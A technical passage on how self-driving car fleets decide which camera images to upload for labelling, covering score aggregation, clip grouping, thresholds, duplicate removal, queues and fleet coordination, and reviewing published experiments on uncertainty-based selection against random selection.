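An uncertainty score only ranks images. To turn the ranking into uploads, a car needs a decision rule, which usually has five steps:

- combine the scores of the objects in an image into one score for the image
- group neighbouring images into clips
- compare the score with a threshold
- remove images or clips that repeat others
- rank what is left until the car has a connection.

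Each step affects which errors reach the server, even if the score itself stays the same.

### Combining object scores into an image score

A detector gives each object its own uncertainty score *u*ᵢ. *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2018) describes three simple ways to combine the scores of the *M* objects in an image:

- the maximum, max *u*ᵢ
- the mean, (1/*M*) Σ *u*ᵢ
- the sum, Σ *u*ᵢ.

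The table shows how they treat three invented images.

| Image | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Sum of the three highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 parked cars, each scoring 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.50 | 0.45 |
| One doubtful pedestrian (0.90) and nine clear cars (0.02 each) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| One distant traffic light (0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mean ranks the pedestrian last because the low scores of the nine clear cars outweigh the score of the one doubtful object. *Evaluating Zero-cost Active Learning for Object Detection* (2022) gives the example of a detector that recognises faces very well and confuses everything else, yet still gives nearly every image a low mean score. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) notes the same problem with satellite images, which often contain many easy objects.

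The sum ranks the car park first, although the detector's uncertainty about each car is low. Summing the entropy of all detected objects is nevertheless very common, according to *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection* (2026). On busy streets, this score may mostly reflect the number of objects. *FrameScope* (2026), a study of image selection on board vehicles, found that the number of objects does not reliably indicate a useful image when driving conditions change.

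The maximum ranks the pedestrian first, but it depends on a single detection. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020) warns that this makes it sensitive to outliers. A reflection in a shop window could trigger an upload.

In experiments, the best method depends on whether the budget is counted in images or in labelled objects. *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2022) compared the three methods on a small artificial test set. For the same number of images, the sum gave the best detector, followed by the maximum and then the mean. But the sum selects images with many objects, which take longer to label. For the same number of labelled objects, the mean did best with two of the four uncertainty scores, entropy and margin. An earlier test on ordinary photographs, reported in *VILOD* (2025), also favoured the sum, and all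 three methods beat random selection there. A mobile connection limits the number of images, while labelling companies often charge per object, so an operator should compare the methods using whichever limit is tighter.

A capped sum is a reasonable compromise. *Generative Verification* (2026) adds up the scores of the most confident detections in each image, up to three, which prevents crowded scenes from dominating. A trigger should use the three most uncertain detections instead, as in the last column of the table. Detectors sometimes draw several boxes around one object, so it also helps to remove similar boxes before adding up the scores. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this.

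None of these methods helps with objects that the detector misses. *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* gives an image without detections a score of zero, whether the street is empty or the detector has missed the only pedestrian.

### Grouping images into clips

Developers often want a few seconds of recording instead of a single image, for example because later images may show a distant traffic light more clearly. The car therefore keeps the last few seconds in memory. When an image passes the threshold, the car might save the five seconds before and after it. If another image passes during that time, the car extends the clip.

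The clip also needs a score, which can again be a mean, sum or maximum. The mean over 10 seconds gives little weight to a pedestrian the detector was uncertain about for half a second. The sum gives high scores to long clips, such as one recorded while the car waits behind an unusual trailer. The maximum may come from one image spoiled by glare. To prevent this, the operator can require at least three high-scoring images out of five in a row, but the car will then miss events that affect only one or two images.

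Clips also use the budget quickly. At 10 images a second, a 10-second clip contains 100 images, so a car limited to 20 images a day cannot send one complete clip. If labelling is the tighter limit, the car can send the whole clip as compressed video, and people can label a few of its images instead of all of them.

*BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models, describes a way to thin out recordings before training. Neighbouring images count as repeats if the model's internal features for them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. The method keeps √*L* images from a run of *L* repeats, rounded up and evenly spaced, with a minimum of two. A 30-second wait at a red light would shrink from 300 images to 18. The rule removed about 15% of the images in *BLUE*'s training set.

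### Setting the threshold and limiting repeats

Suppose a car scores 100,000 images a day, which is just under three hours of driving at 10 images a second, and may send 20. The threshold τ must then satisfy

*P*(*u* > τ) = 20/100,000 = 0.0002,

so it is the 99.98th percentile of the scores.

The operator has to estimate this percentile from earlier recordings. One car's recordings from one day are not enough, because only 20 images lie above the percentile and all of them may come from the same two seconds. A thousand cars provide 20,000 such images a day, from many different roads.

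Even a well-estimated threshold fails when conditions change. Suppose it snows, and 1,000 of the car's images pass. If the car sends them in the order they arrive, it may use up its budget in the first two seconds of snow. If it sends the 20 with the highest scores, they may all show the same junction. The car therefore needs a second rule to choose among near-duplicates. A simple one is to:

- select the image with the highest score
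- remove every other image whose features are within a set distance of it
- repeat until 20 images are selected or none are left.

If the 1,000 images show 40 places, with 25 images of each, and the features separate the places correctly, the car sends one image from each of the 20 highest-scoring places. This takes at most 20,000 comparisons, which is little work for an onboard computer.

A car that compares image features to find repeats can discard images it should upload. Snow changes the whole image, so an empty snowy street and a snowy street with a child on a sledge may have nearly the same features, and the car might discard the image with the child as a repeat. Comparing the features of the uncertain objects, rather than those of the whole image, makes this less likely. A limit on how often a car may upload, which Tesla also uses, doesn't require features, but it can exclude an unrelated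 event that happens soon after an upload.

Removing repeats may reduce the share of uploads that contain an error, because the car skips some high-scoring images and uploads lower-scoring ones instead. The more varied uploads are probably still more useful for training.

### Fixed thresholds, adaptive thresholds and queues

An adaptive threshold follows recent scores to keep the number of uploads steady. After a week of snow, the threshold may be so high that the car does not upload a clear-weather image in which the network is unsure about a pedestrian. It may also fall so low after a week on empty motorways that the car uploads images the network handles well.

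In a master's thesis, *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, Lindberg (2026) measured how far a fixed threshold can miss its target. The score was the distance between an image's features and those of a reference set, so it measured novelty rather than uncertainty, but the threshold has the same function. Lindberg used 2,000 images of daytime city driving to set the threshold to accept 20% of images, then applied it to about 88,000 images of other driving in Europe. It accepted 77% of them, including almost every image taken at night.

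Lindberg then recalculated the reference set and the threshold after every 1,600 accepted images, using the latest version of the detector. The acceptance rate stayed between 21% and 27% in the four main variants. The new reference set had to keep the original 2,000 images. Without them, one variant's acceptance rate fell to 14%, because the method compared new images only with those it had recently accepted.

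The adaptive threshold kept accepting more than 10% of images even during long stretches of familiar driving. This happened because the threshold was a percentile. If a fifth of the reference images exceed it, about a fifth of similar new images will too. Selecting images also improved training only slightly. The detectors scored about 0.24 on a standard accuracy measure, and those trained on selected images beat those trained on the same number of random images by at most 0.007. Lindberg suggests that a dark image with few objects can be very novel but add little to the detector's training.

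A car that uploads once a day can use a priority queue, which is a list of stored images sorted by score. Once a 20-image list is full, each new image replaces the lowest-scoring one if its score is higher. By evening the list contains the day's 20 highest-scoring images, and the car has stayed within its upload limit without having to know the day's scores in advance. If the connection is short, the car can send the highest-scoring images first.

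The car has to check for repeats whenever an image enters the list. If it waits until evening, 20 images of one junction may already have pushed out all the others, which the car cannot recover. One solution is to let a new image that resembles a stored one replace only that image.

A queue of the day's 20 highest-scoring images fills up even on uneventful days. A fixed minimum score prevents this, so the car sends at most 20 images, and none if no image reaches the minimum. If a car has no connection for a week, the operator must also decide whether to rank all seven days together. A single list of 140 images might come almost entirely from one snowy day, while seven daily lists of 20 would keep something from every day.

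### HarvestNet: selecting images of a wanted class

Chinchali, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Training Data for Continual Learning Between Robots and the Cloud*, compared an adaptive threshold with a priority queue in a system called HarvestNet. They start from a general statement of the problem. In each round, such as a day, a robot records *T* images and can store only *N* of them. At the end of the round it uploads these, people label them, and the server retrains the network. The goal is to find the selection rule π that gives the final network the lowest loss on a separate test set:

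π* = argmin *L*(final network, test set), with at most *N* images per round.

Trying every possible selection is infeasible, because a drone that records 4,500 images in 15 minutes and stores 2,000 of them has about 4 × 10¹³⁴⁰ ways to choose which to keep.

Chinchali and colleagues also estimated the cost of collecting data without such a rule, assuming 2019 prices and a fleet of ten cars that each drive four hours a day.

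| | One dashcam per car | Video and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, per month | $172.50 | $31,200 |
| Upload time at 10 gigabits per second, per day | 3 minutes | 8.9 hours |
| Drawing boxes in 1% of images, per month | $15,876 | $95,256 |
| Outlining objects exactly in 1% of images, per month | $275,400 | $1,652,400 |

Labelling costs more than storage in both cases, even though people label only 1% of the images. For the dashcams, drawing the boxes costs 92 times as much as storing all the video. Labelling may therefore limit the upload budget of such a fleet more than its connection does.

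HarvestNet needs an operator to name a class that the network handles badly, such as construction sites, and to provide a few examples. In round *i*, the robot stores an image if

*p*(wanted class) > τᵢ.

After each round, the server uses the new labels and the retrained network to calculate the threshold that best separates wanted images from others. The threshold has to change because early versions of the network often give low confidence to real examples of the class. For face recognition, HarvestNet instead stores an image if its features are close enough to those of 18 example images.

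HarvestNet uploads images that the network confidently assigns to the target class, which is nearly the opposite of what an uncertainty trigger does. If the network gives a real construction site a 5% probability of being one, HarvestNet will probably not upload the image, although the network may learn more from it than from sites it already recognises.

Chinchali and colleagues tested HarvestNet on videos of faces and on three months of dashcam video, in which it had to find construction sites and Waymo self-driving cars. They compared it with random selection, a rule without adaptive thresholds that stored each image with a probability based on confidence or similarity, and an "oracle" that recognised the wanted class perfectly.

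- For faces, the final network was up to 1.68 times as accurate as with the simpler rules, and reached at least 92% of the oracle's accuracy.
- For Waymo cars, it was up to 1.11 times as accurate, and reached 93.5% of the oracle's accuracy.
- For construction sites, it was more than 1.38 times as accurate as with the non-adaptive rule, and reached 87% of the oracle's accuracy.

Retraining used 18% to 34% of the available images, which reduced the costs of storage, labelling and computing by 66% to 81%. A random selection of the same size would have saved as much, so the evidence for selecting images by uncertainty has to come from the accuracy figures.

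The adaptive threshold also beat the priority queue, though by a smaller margin. The queue did worse when the wanted images were spread unevenly over the days, because it filled with irrelevant images on days that had no wanted ones. Chinchali and colleagues consider the queue a reasonable choice where the wanted images arrive more evenly. Either method is fast enough for a small robot. The decision took about 0.3 milliseconds per image on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, because the network had already calculated the confidence.

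The results also show why fleet data is worth collecting. An internet search found fewer than 200 suitable pictures for each class, and networks trained on them correctly classified 41.6% of the Waymo test images and none of the construction images. Many of the pictures were clear close-ups made for marketing, whereas on real roads other objects often hide part of the view.

HarvestNet works only when an operator already knows what the network gets wrong. Chinchali and colleagues warn that it may fail for things so rare that nobody has enough examples to start with. For unknown weak points, they suggest storing images with high entropy but leave this to future work. Their results support selecting images on board and updating the threshold from the server, but don't show that an uncertainty trigger works.

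### Comparing new images with the data already held

A rule that scores each image separately cannot recognise that the fleet already has plenty of similar images. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, classify triggers on this basis. The group works at FZI, a research centre in Karlsruhe. A data-intrinsic trigger judges a sample *x* alone, while a dataset-specific trigger compares it with the existing dataset *D*:

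- data-intrinsic: *T*(*x*) is either true or false
- dataset-specific: *T*(*D*, *x*) is a number.

Data-intrinsic triggers include rules about signals, such as hard braking, and rules about content, such as "a cyclist is in the image". They also include comparisons between expected and observed behaviour, as in shadow mode. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) uses the same distinction and notes that simple rules run efficiently on a car's computer.

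Uncertainty triggers have features of both dataset-specific and data-intrinsic triggers. Reis and colleagues list uncertainty among the methods for detecting anomalies, which they treat as dataset-specific, because what counts as normal depends on the network's training data. But the network doesn't change until the next update, so in the car the trigger behaves like a data-intrinsic one. On the snowy day, the thousandth image can score as high as the first, even though the car has already recorded 999 like it.

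They propose a closed loop instead, in which every decision takes account of the data collected so far. For each new image *x*, the car:

- computes the features *z* = φ(*x*)
- calculates the image's value, ψ = *V*(θ̂, θ*, *z*), where θ̂ is a short summary of the current dataset and θ* describes the dataset the operator wants
- keeps or discards the image depending on ψ
- updates θ̂.

Suppose the operator wants equal numbers of day and night images and has 900 day images and 100 night images. A new night image then has a high value and a new day image a low one. Once the fleet has collected 800 more night images, both have the same value. To compute these values, the car needs only the summary θ̂, not the dataset.

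*From Big Data to Fast Data* contains no experiments, but the group had tested two such methods in 2025. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*, keep an image with a probability that depends on its distance *d* from the average of the images so far:

*P*(keep) = 1 − exp(−*d*²/2)

After a warm-up period, the probability of keeping an image depends on *d*, its distance from the average, scaled by how much the images vary. The probability is 0 at the average, 39% at a distance of 1 and 86% at a distance of 2. In a test on 1,356 images from a 20-minute drive, the aim was to collect similar numbers of images for each number of visible vehicles. The method kept 817 images, about 40% fewer, and reduced the relative variation between the group sizes from 0.73 to 0.54. Scenes with more than 17 vehicles remained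 scarce because the method can only select from images the car recorded. Reis and colleagues did not train a network on the selected images, so the test does not show whether the better balance improves performance.

The other method, in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording* (Reis, Ransiek and colleagues, 2025), works on single objects. It cuts each object out of the image, computes its features *z* and measures how far they lie from the objects collected so far:

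novelty = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the earlier features and Σ is their covariance. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the car records the image and updates μ and Σ. The computing time stays constant because μ and Σ stay the same size. A desktop computer with a graphics card processed at least 32 images a second.

Reis and colleagues tested the score on photographs of German traffic signs, which they duplicated up to 16 times to imitate repetitive driving. In one example, the method kept the first 78 images and rejected every image after number 52,983, whereas Lindberg's adaptive threshold continued to accept familiar images.

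They then trained a small classifier on the selected images. When the data contained no duplicates, discarding 10% of the photographs raised its test accuracy from 42% to 44%. When the data contained eight copies of each photograph, the method could discard more than 90% of the images without reducing accuracy. Stricter filtering made the classes more balanced, but beyond some point accuracy collapsed because too few images were left. The evidence is modest because the classifier recognised fewer than half of the test signs, and exact copies are easier to filter out than the similar images of real driving.

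A novelty score can also respond to the wrong kind of difference. In *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), the score mostly reflected which dataset a driving clip came from. Its average precision at selecting useful clips was 0.89 when the test mixed several datasets (chance was 0.50), but only 0.29 within one dataset (chance was 0.24). In a fleet, a similar score might select every image from a new camera model, whether or not the network makes errors on them. It seems safer to select images by uncertainty first and then use novelty to remove repeats.

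### Coordinating the cars

A car's record of its own uploads doesn't include what other cars are sending. Suppose the server needs 10 images of snow and 10 of sunshine, and two cars can send 10 images each. Car A has images of both, but car B has only images of sunshine. If each car plans separately, A sends five of each and B sends 10 of sunshine, so the server receives five images of snow and 15 of sunshine. If A's plan takes B's into account, A sends 10 images of snow, and the server receives 10 of each.

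Akcin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Games*, turn this into a general method. Each car *i* chooses *a*ᵢ, the number of images of each class to send, to minimise

*L*(*c* + Σₖ *P*ₖ*a*ₖ, target), with at most *N* images per car.

Here *c* is the number of images of each class already on the server, *L* measures the distance from the target, and the sum runs over all cars. The matrix *P*ₖ corrects for the network's errors. If 20% of the images that a car classifies as snow really show rain, ten uploads of "snow" count as eight of snow and two of rain.

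First, each car makes a plan as though it were alone and shares the expected result with the others. The cars then take turns improving their plans, treating the other plans as fixed, until no car changes its plan. Akcin and colleagues prove that this leads to the same optimum as central planning with full knowledge of every car's data. One round is enough as long as the server still needs more images than the cars can send that day.

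Simulations of the method used four image collections. In each round of the simplest test, 20 robots each saw 2,000 handwritten digits and sent two. Coordination brought the collected data 24% to 45% closer to the target than when robots planned alone. The accuracy of the retrained networks improved by only 1.4% for digits and 1.7% for small photographs of objects, but by 21.9% for weather conditions and 12.4% for driving scenes.

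Akcin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit extremely large fleets, because every car has to communicate with all the others. A thousand cars form almost 500,000 pairs. The method also requires a list of classes. One class can be "unknown", but the cars then cannot detect whether they are all sending the same unknown object.

Coordinating through the server requires less communication. Lindberg tested this with four simulated cars. After each round, the server took an equal number of accepted images from each car, calculated a common reference set and threshold, and sent both to all four cars. In the early rounds, the car driving in bad weather and darkness accepted 55% to 60% of its images, while the car on familiar city streets accepted less than 20%. A common threshold thus gives cars in unfamiliar conditions more of the fleet's budget than equal daily quotas would.

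A thousand cars could still upload images of the same damaged traffic light on the same day, because the reference set changes only between rounds. To avoid this, the cars could first send just the features of their candidate images, then upload only the images the server requests. At 512 features per image and two bytes per feature, the features of 1,000 candidates from each of 1,000 cars would total about 1 gigabyte. The cars would have to store the images until the server replied.

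A selection rule cannot make up for cars that send nothing. Some owners do not consent to data collection, and some cars rarely have a good connection, for example in remote areas. If these cars also drive on unusual roads, the training data will lack the conditions where the network is most uncertain. A larger upload budget for similar cars that do send data can reduce the imbalance, if the fleet has any.

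## Whether the uploaded cases improve the next network

Engineers can test premise 3 by training two networks, one with extra data chosen by uncertainty and the other with the same amount of extra data chosen another way, then comparing them on the same test images. Most such tests use recordings already on a server, so they can show that uncertain images make good training data, but not that a car could have picked them out while driving.

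### NVIDIA's night-time test

*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* describes the best-known test, in which NVIDIA engineers wanted a detector to find more pedestrians and bicycles at night. The detector had been trained on 850,000 images, few of which showed people or bicycles in the dark. An ensemble of eight detectors scored 2 million unlabelled night images from cars on the road, and the engineers took the 19,000 with the highest scores, alternating between the two classes. For comparison, human experts picked 19,000 night images that they expected to help most. Both sets took about the same time to label.

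The engineers held back a tenth of each set for testing, added the rest to the original 850,000 images and retrained the network. The table shows the percentage improvement in average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy.

| | Experts' choice, tested on both sets | Ensemble's choice, tested on both sets | Experts' choice, tested on experts' images | Ensemble's choice, tested on experts' images |
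|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | +1.36 | +5.94 | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| Pedestrians | +0.74 | +3.28 | +1.28 | +1.35 |
| Cars | +0.62 | +1.07 | +0.58 | +0.28 |

NVIDIA summarises this as a threefold gain for pedestrians and a 4.4-fold gain for bicycles, and Shapiro repeats both figures in *What Is Active Learning?*, an article on the company's blog. Both are ratios of two improvements, so they don't mean that the detector found 4.4 times as many bicycles. The threefold figure is also doubtful, because the study's text gives the experts' improvement for pedestrians as 1.1% but its table gives 0.74%, which would make that ratio 4.4 as well.

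The ratios depend heavily on the test images, and neither test set is a random sample of night driving. The ensemble selected half of the combined test set, so that half resembles the ensemble's training data and favours it. On the experts' test images, the ensemble's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.4 for bicycles and almost disappears for pedestrians. But those images favour the experts in the same way. The experts also often picked runs of neighbouring video frames, which would increase the bias if frames from the same run ended up in both the training and the test data.

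The engineers also did not train a detector on 19,000 images picked at random from the 2 million. The experiment therefore shows that the ensemble chose images at least as well as experts did, without anyone having to browse the recordings, but not how much better either selection was than a random one.

The ensemble selected from a stored pool of 2 million images that the cars had already recorded and delivered. Its eight detectors would be too slow to score every image on board, so a fleet would need a faster score. It would also have to set an upload threshold in advance. Either change could reduce the gain.

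### Gains over random selection

NVIDIA's engineers compared uncertainty with random selection in a separate experiment, using 847,000 images that people had already labelled. They trained an ensemble of six detectors on 100,000 random images, added 200,000 more chosen either at random or by the ensemble's uncertainty, and trained a new detector on all 300,000. The new detector's average precision was 73.4 when the added images were random and 75.3 when they were the ones on which the ensemble disagreed most. Choosing the images with the highest total entropy across all their boxes gave the best result, 75.7, but those images contained 7.1 million boxes, compared with 3.7 million in the random ones, so they would have cost far more to label.

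Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less memory on board than an ensemble, reached only 72.0, below random selection.

The engineers then repeated the selection for three rounds:

| Training images | Chosen by ensemble disagreement | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| 500,000 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 700,000 | 69.5 | 69.2 |

The advantage shrinks because the larger sets take up most of the pool. Two sets of 700,000 images from a pool of about 850,000 must have at least 550,000 in common. A fleet uploads a very small share of what it records, so it is closer to the first row. Training on the entire pool gave 69.0, less than training on the 300,000 chosen images.

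Marvi and colleagues found something similar for their evidential network, which predicts the paths of other road users. They trained it on a random half of Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 driving scenes, then added another quarter of the data and continued training. The error below is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted one.

| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
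| Random half | 0.86 m |
| Half plus a random quarter | 0.85 m |
| Half plus the quarter with the largest errors | 0.81 m |
| Half plus the most uncertain quarter | 0.81 m |
| All the data | 0.83 m |

Training on the uncertain selection gave better results than training on the full data on all seven measures. Extra training time is unlikely to be the reason, because the random quarter got the same extra training and did worse than the full data. However, the differences are only a few centimetres, and the results do not show how much they vary between training runs.

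Selecting the cases with the largest errors worked no better than selecting by uncertainty, even though it requires the right answers, which a car does not have. In the examples Marvi and colleagues looked at, the largest errors were mostly in fast, straight driving, where a slight misjudgement of speed adds up to several metres. In the most uncertain scenes, the driver's next move depended on somebody else, such as a pedestrian close to the car. A trigger that found every large error would therefore not necessarily collect the best training data.

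The gains are smaller for ordinary image classification. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) compared several methods on four collections of small images and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on two of the collections, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers).

| Selection method | CIFAR-10, a quarter of the way | CIFAR-10, at the end | SVHN, a quarter of the way | SVHN, at the end |
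|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.5 | 63.8 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| Lowest confidence | 54.9 | 66.1 | 82.6 | 89.5 |
| BALD (mutual information) | 54.8 | 65.9 | 82.6 | 88.9 |
| Core-set (diversity) | 54.7 | 65.0 | 82.6 | 89.1 |
| BADGE (uncertainty and diversity) | 55.2 | 67.0 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| Calibration error first | 55.6 | 67.0 | 83.6 | 90.1 |

Across the four collections, choosing the images with the lowest confidence gave 0.2 to 0.9 points more accuracy than random choice after a quarter of the rounds, and about 2 points more at the end. The saving in labels looks more useful, because on every collection the lowest-confidence method matched random choice's final accuracy within three quarters of the rounds. Saving a quarter of the labelling is worthwhile for a fleet, though it is far less than the 500-fold saving in Lewis and Gale's best case.

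The last row is Bui and colleagues' own method. It estimates how far the network's probabilities *h*(*x*) for a new image *x* are from the truth, using labelled images *x*ᵢ that received similar probabilities:

error(*x*) = ‖ Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ / Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*) ‖

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of *x*ᵢ, and the weight *k* is large when the two sets of probabilities are similar. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 80% on images with similar probabilities, but only 60% of them are cats, the estimated error is large. The method selects images with the largest estimated errors first and breaks ties by choosing the lowest confidence. Its final accuracy was 0.4 to 2.3 points higher than that of choosing by confidence alone. But like other scores based only on the network's probabilities, the estimated error cannot distinguish a confident error from an equally confident correct answer.

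### Collecting driving data at uncertain moments

Some of the largest gains come from an early study in a driving simulator. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* trained a network to steer and accelerate from recordings of human drivers, and measured its uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes. The table shows how often the trained networks completed a set of junctions in the town where the recordings were made and in a new town.

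| Training data | Familiar town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Small starter set | 41% | 24% |
| Starter set plus random recordings | 52% | 34% |
| Starter set plus the most uncertain recordings | 68% | 51% |
| All recordings | 55% | 40% |
| Starter set plus new driving, with noise added to the steering | 73% | 51% |
| Starter set plus new driving, with a person taking over when the network was uncertain | 74% | 61% |

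Training on the uncertain recordings gave a success rate 16 or 17 points higher than training on the same amount of random data. Part of this gain may come from the test, which consisted entirely of junctions. The network was more uncertain in turns than when it followed a lane, so the uncertain recordings probably included more turns. In the familiar town, both networks drove 0.9 km between infractions such as collisions.

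For the last row, the network drove until its uncertainty over a short period passed a threshold, and then a person took over. The person's steering served as the label, so nobody had to label the recordings afterwards. Collecting data this way also led to fewer infractions, 14% compared with about 20% for the methods that added noise or switched drivers at random. An operator could do the same with test cars and safety drivers. In a customer's car, an uncertainty trigger can only record situations the car gets into anyway.

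### Data chosen by an older network

By the time people have labelled a fleet's uploads, developers may be working on a different network. The old network will have chosen data for a successor that may be uncertain about other images. *Back to the Future* (Frickenstein, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such data is still useful. The group, from BMW and two universities, used networks that classify every pixel of a street scene. Each network chose a fifth of the 2,975 training images in the Cityscapes collection, mostly by entropy, and the group trained the other networks on those images. The table gives the average percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions for three of the five networks.

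| Network trained | Data chosen by MobileNetV3 | Data chosen by ResNet-50 | Data chosen by Xception-65 | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 71.2 |
| Xception-65 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 72.4 |

When two other image collections are included, data selected by the older network beat random data in 25 of 28 pairings. The gain of up to 3.2 points is about as large as when a network selects its own data, so an operator can keep the fleet's uploads when the architecture changes.

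The smallest networks were often the best at selecting images. MobileNetV3 needs about an eighth of the computation of Xception-65, yet the images it selected were better than Xception-65's own selection, even for training Xception-65. This helps because an old car's computer may only be able to run a small network. Frickenstein and colleagues estimate that an Nvidia Jetson TX2 would need 47 milliseconds per image for MobileNetV3 and 395 for Xception-65.

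Frickenstein and colleagues suggest that small networks separate images better because their entropies cover a wider range. This cannot be the whole explanation, since widening a score's range doesn't change the ranking. A wider range would help only if the large networks' entropies were so close together that chance differences decided the order.

All three pairings that did worse than random data were on ADE20K, a varied collection with 150 classes. In the worst of them, a smaller network scored 10.3 when trained on data selected using Xception-65, compared with 11.5 for random data. With scores this low, the networks had barely learned the task, so their uncertainty may have been a poor guide to what to label.

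### Examples the network cannot learn

Selecting by uncertainty can fail completely if a network is most uncertain about examples it cannot learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this with networks that answer questions about photographs. They tried lowest confidence, entropy, BALD and core-set selection with five models on four datasets. None of these methods reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

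To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained on the whole pool and recorded how much probability the model gave the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability started low and stayed low. They inspected 100 of these questions from each of two datasets. The questions required reading text in the image, outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, or had more than one reasonable answer. They call these questions collective outliers because they occur in groups rather than in isolation.

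Every selection method preferred these questions. The uncertainty methods chose them because the models had low confidence in their answers. Core-set selection chose them because they looked different from the data already labelled. The models learned nothing useful from them, so the questions still looked different in the next round.

A fleet could have the same problem with traffic lights that are only three pixels high after the network shrinks the image. People could label them correctly from the original recording, but the network still could not tell red from amber.

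When Karamcheti and colleagues removed outliers by deleting the half of the pool that the model learned least well, selecting by uncertainty needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Deleting a quarter helped less, and deleting a tenth helped least. However, they could identify these examples only because they had labels for the entire pool, which a fleet operator does not have.

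They suggest training a separate classifier to recognise unlearnable examples, but did not test one. An operator could build such a classifier from earlier uploads by checking which labelled images the network still gets wrong after training on them. Keeping these images would be safer than deleting them, because a later network with a higher resolution may be able to learn from them.

### Uncertain images with unreliable labels

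Labellers also make more mistakes on ambiguous images. Suppose that half of 10,000 uploads are blurred traffic lights and that labellers guess the colour wrong 40% of the time. The training set then gains 2,000 wrong labels, all on the kind of image the network is more likely to misclassify. Labellers can reduce the damage by marking such images as unclear so that developers leave them out, but then half of the uploads add nothing to the training set.

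The problem can be worse if a larger network does the labelling. In *Data-Efficient Stream-Based Active Distillation for Scalable Edge Model Deployment*, Manjah, Bary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 fixed cameras that count vehicles with a small detector. A detector with 21 times as many parameters runs on a server and labels the training images for the small one. The large detector also makes mistakes on difficult images, so the cameras send images on which the small detector is confident, which is the opposite of an uncertainty trigger. An image qualifies if its most confident detection is above a threshold that about a tenth of images exceed.

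This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's results, where training on the least uncertain images gave an average precision of 68.0, compared with 73.4 for random ones. But NVIDIA used human labels, which are less likely to be wrong on difficult images. The two rules also choose different images. NVIDIA's least uncertain images were those in which the ensemble did not disagree strongly about anything, and many may have shown little of interest. Manjah and colleagues' rule requires only one clear vehicle, so an image can pass even if it also contains several doubtful ones.

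Their study tested lowest confidence only for narrowing down images that had already passed the high-confidence threshold. It did less well there than choosing varied images, but this does not show that low-confidence images are worse to send. For a fleet with automatic labelling, a sensible compromise would be to have people label the images on which the onboard network is uncertain and let the program label the rest.

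### Near-duplicates in a batch

Uncertain images often come in groups, because neighbouring video frames get similar scores. Several methods therefore combine uncertainty with diversity. The core-set method repeatedly selects the image that is farthest, in feature space, from everything selected so far. NVIDIA's engineers multiplied this distance by the uncertainty score *s*:

next image = argmax *s*(*x*) · min *d*(*x*, *c*), where *c* runs over the images already selected

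An image with a score of 0.9 at a distance of 0.1 from a selected one gets 0.09. An image with a score of 0.5 at a distance of 0.6 gets 0.30, so the method selects it first.

BADGE obtains both properties from a single list of numbers per image. It pretends that the network's top answer is correct and calculates how training on that answer would change the last layer. For class *k* the change is proportional to

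*g*ₖ = (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) **f**,

where **f** are the image's features and *y*ₖ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. With two classes and probabilities of 99/1, the combined length of these changes is 0.014 times the length of **f**. With 50/50 it is 0.71 times, about 50 times as long. BADGE then selects images whose changes are far apart. Confident images all have changes close to zero, and therefore close to each other, so it selects few of them.

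Adding diversity to uncertainty brings a modest improvement. When NVIDIA's engineers selected only 10,000 images, random selection gave an average precision of 69.7, and selecting the images with the highest uncertainty scores gave 70.4. The best versions of three methods that also used diversity reached 71.2 to 71.3, although two other versions fell slightly below uncertainty alone. In Bui and colleagues' tests, BADGE, which combines uncertainty and diversity, finished 0.1 to 0.9 points above selecting the lowest-confidence examples, while core-set selection without an uncertainty score finished 0.4 to 1.1 points below it.

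Video contains more repetition than those collections of separate photographs, so diversity may matter more there. Manjah and colleagues stored eight candidate images for every one a camera could send and used a core-set-like rule to choose among them. The resulting detector was about as good as one trained on all the candidates for the same number of training steps. Storing two candidates per image sent brought much of the gain. A car that is allowed to send 20 images a day would need to store only 40 to 160, but it would also have to run a second network to compute the features.

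Near-duplicates waste the upload and labelling budgets, but they don't necessarily harm training. In a variant of NVIDIA's three-round experiment, the ensemble could also select images already in the training set, so some images counted more than once in training. After the third round, the detector scored 73.2 with 402,000 different images, compared with 69.5 when trained on 700,000 images without repeats. Before paying for more uploads, an operator should check how much the network improves when it trains more often on the hard examples already in storage.

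### Networks that have learned too little

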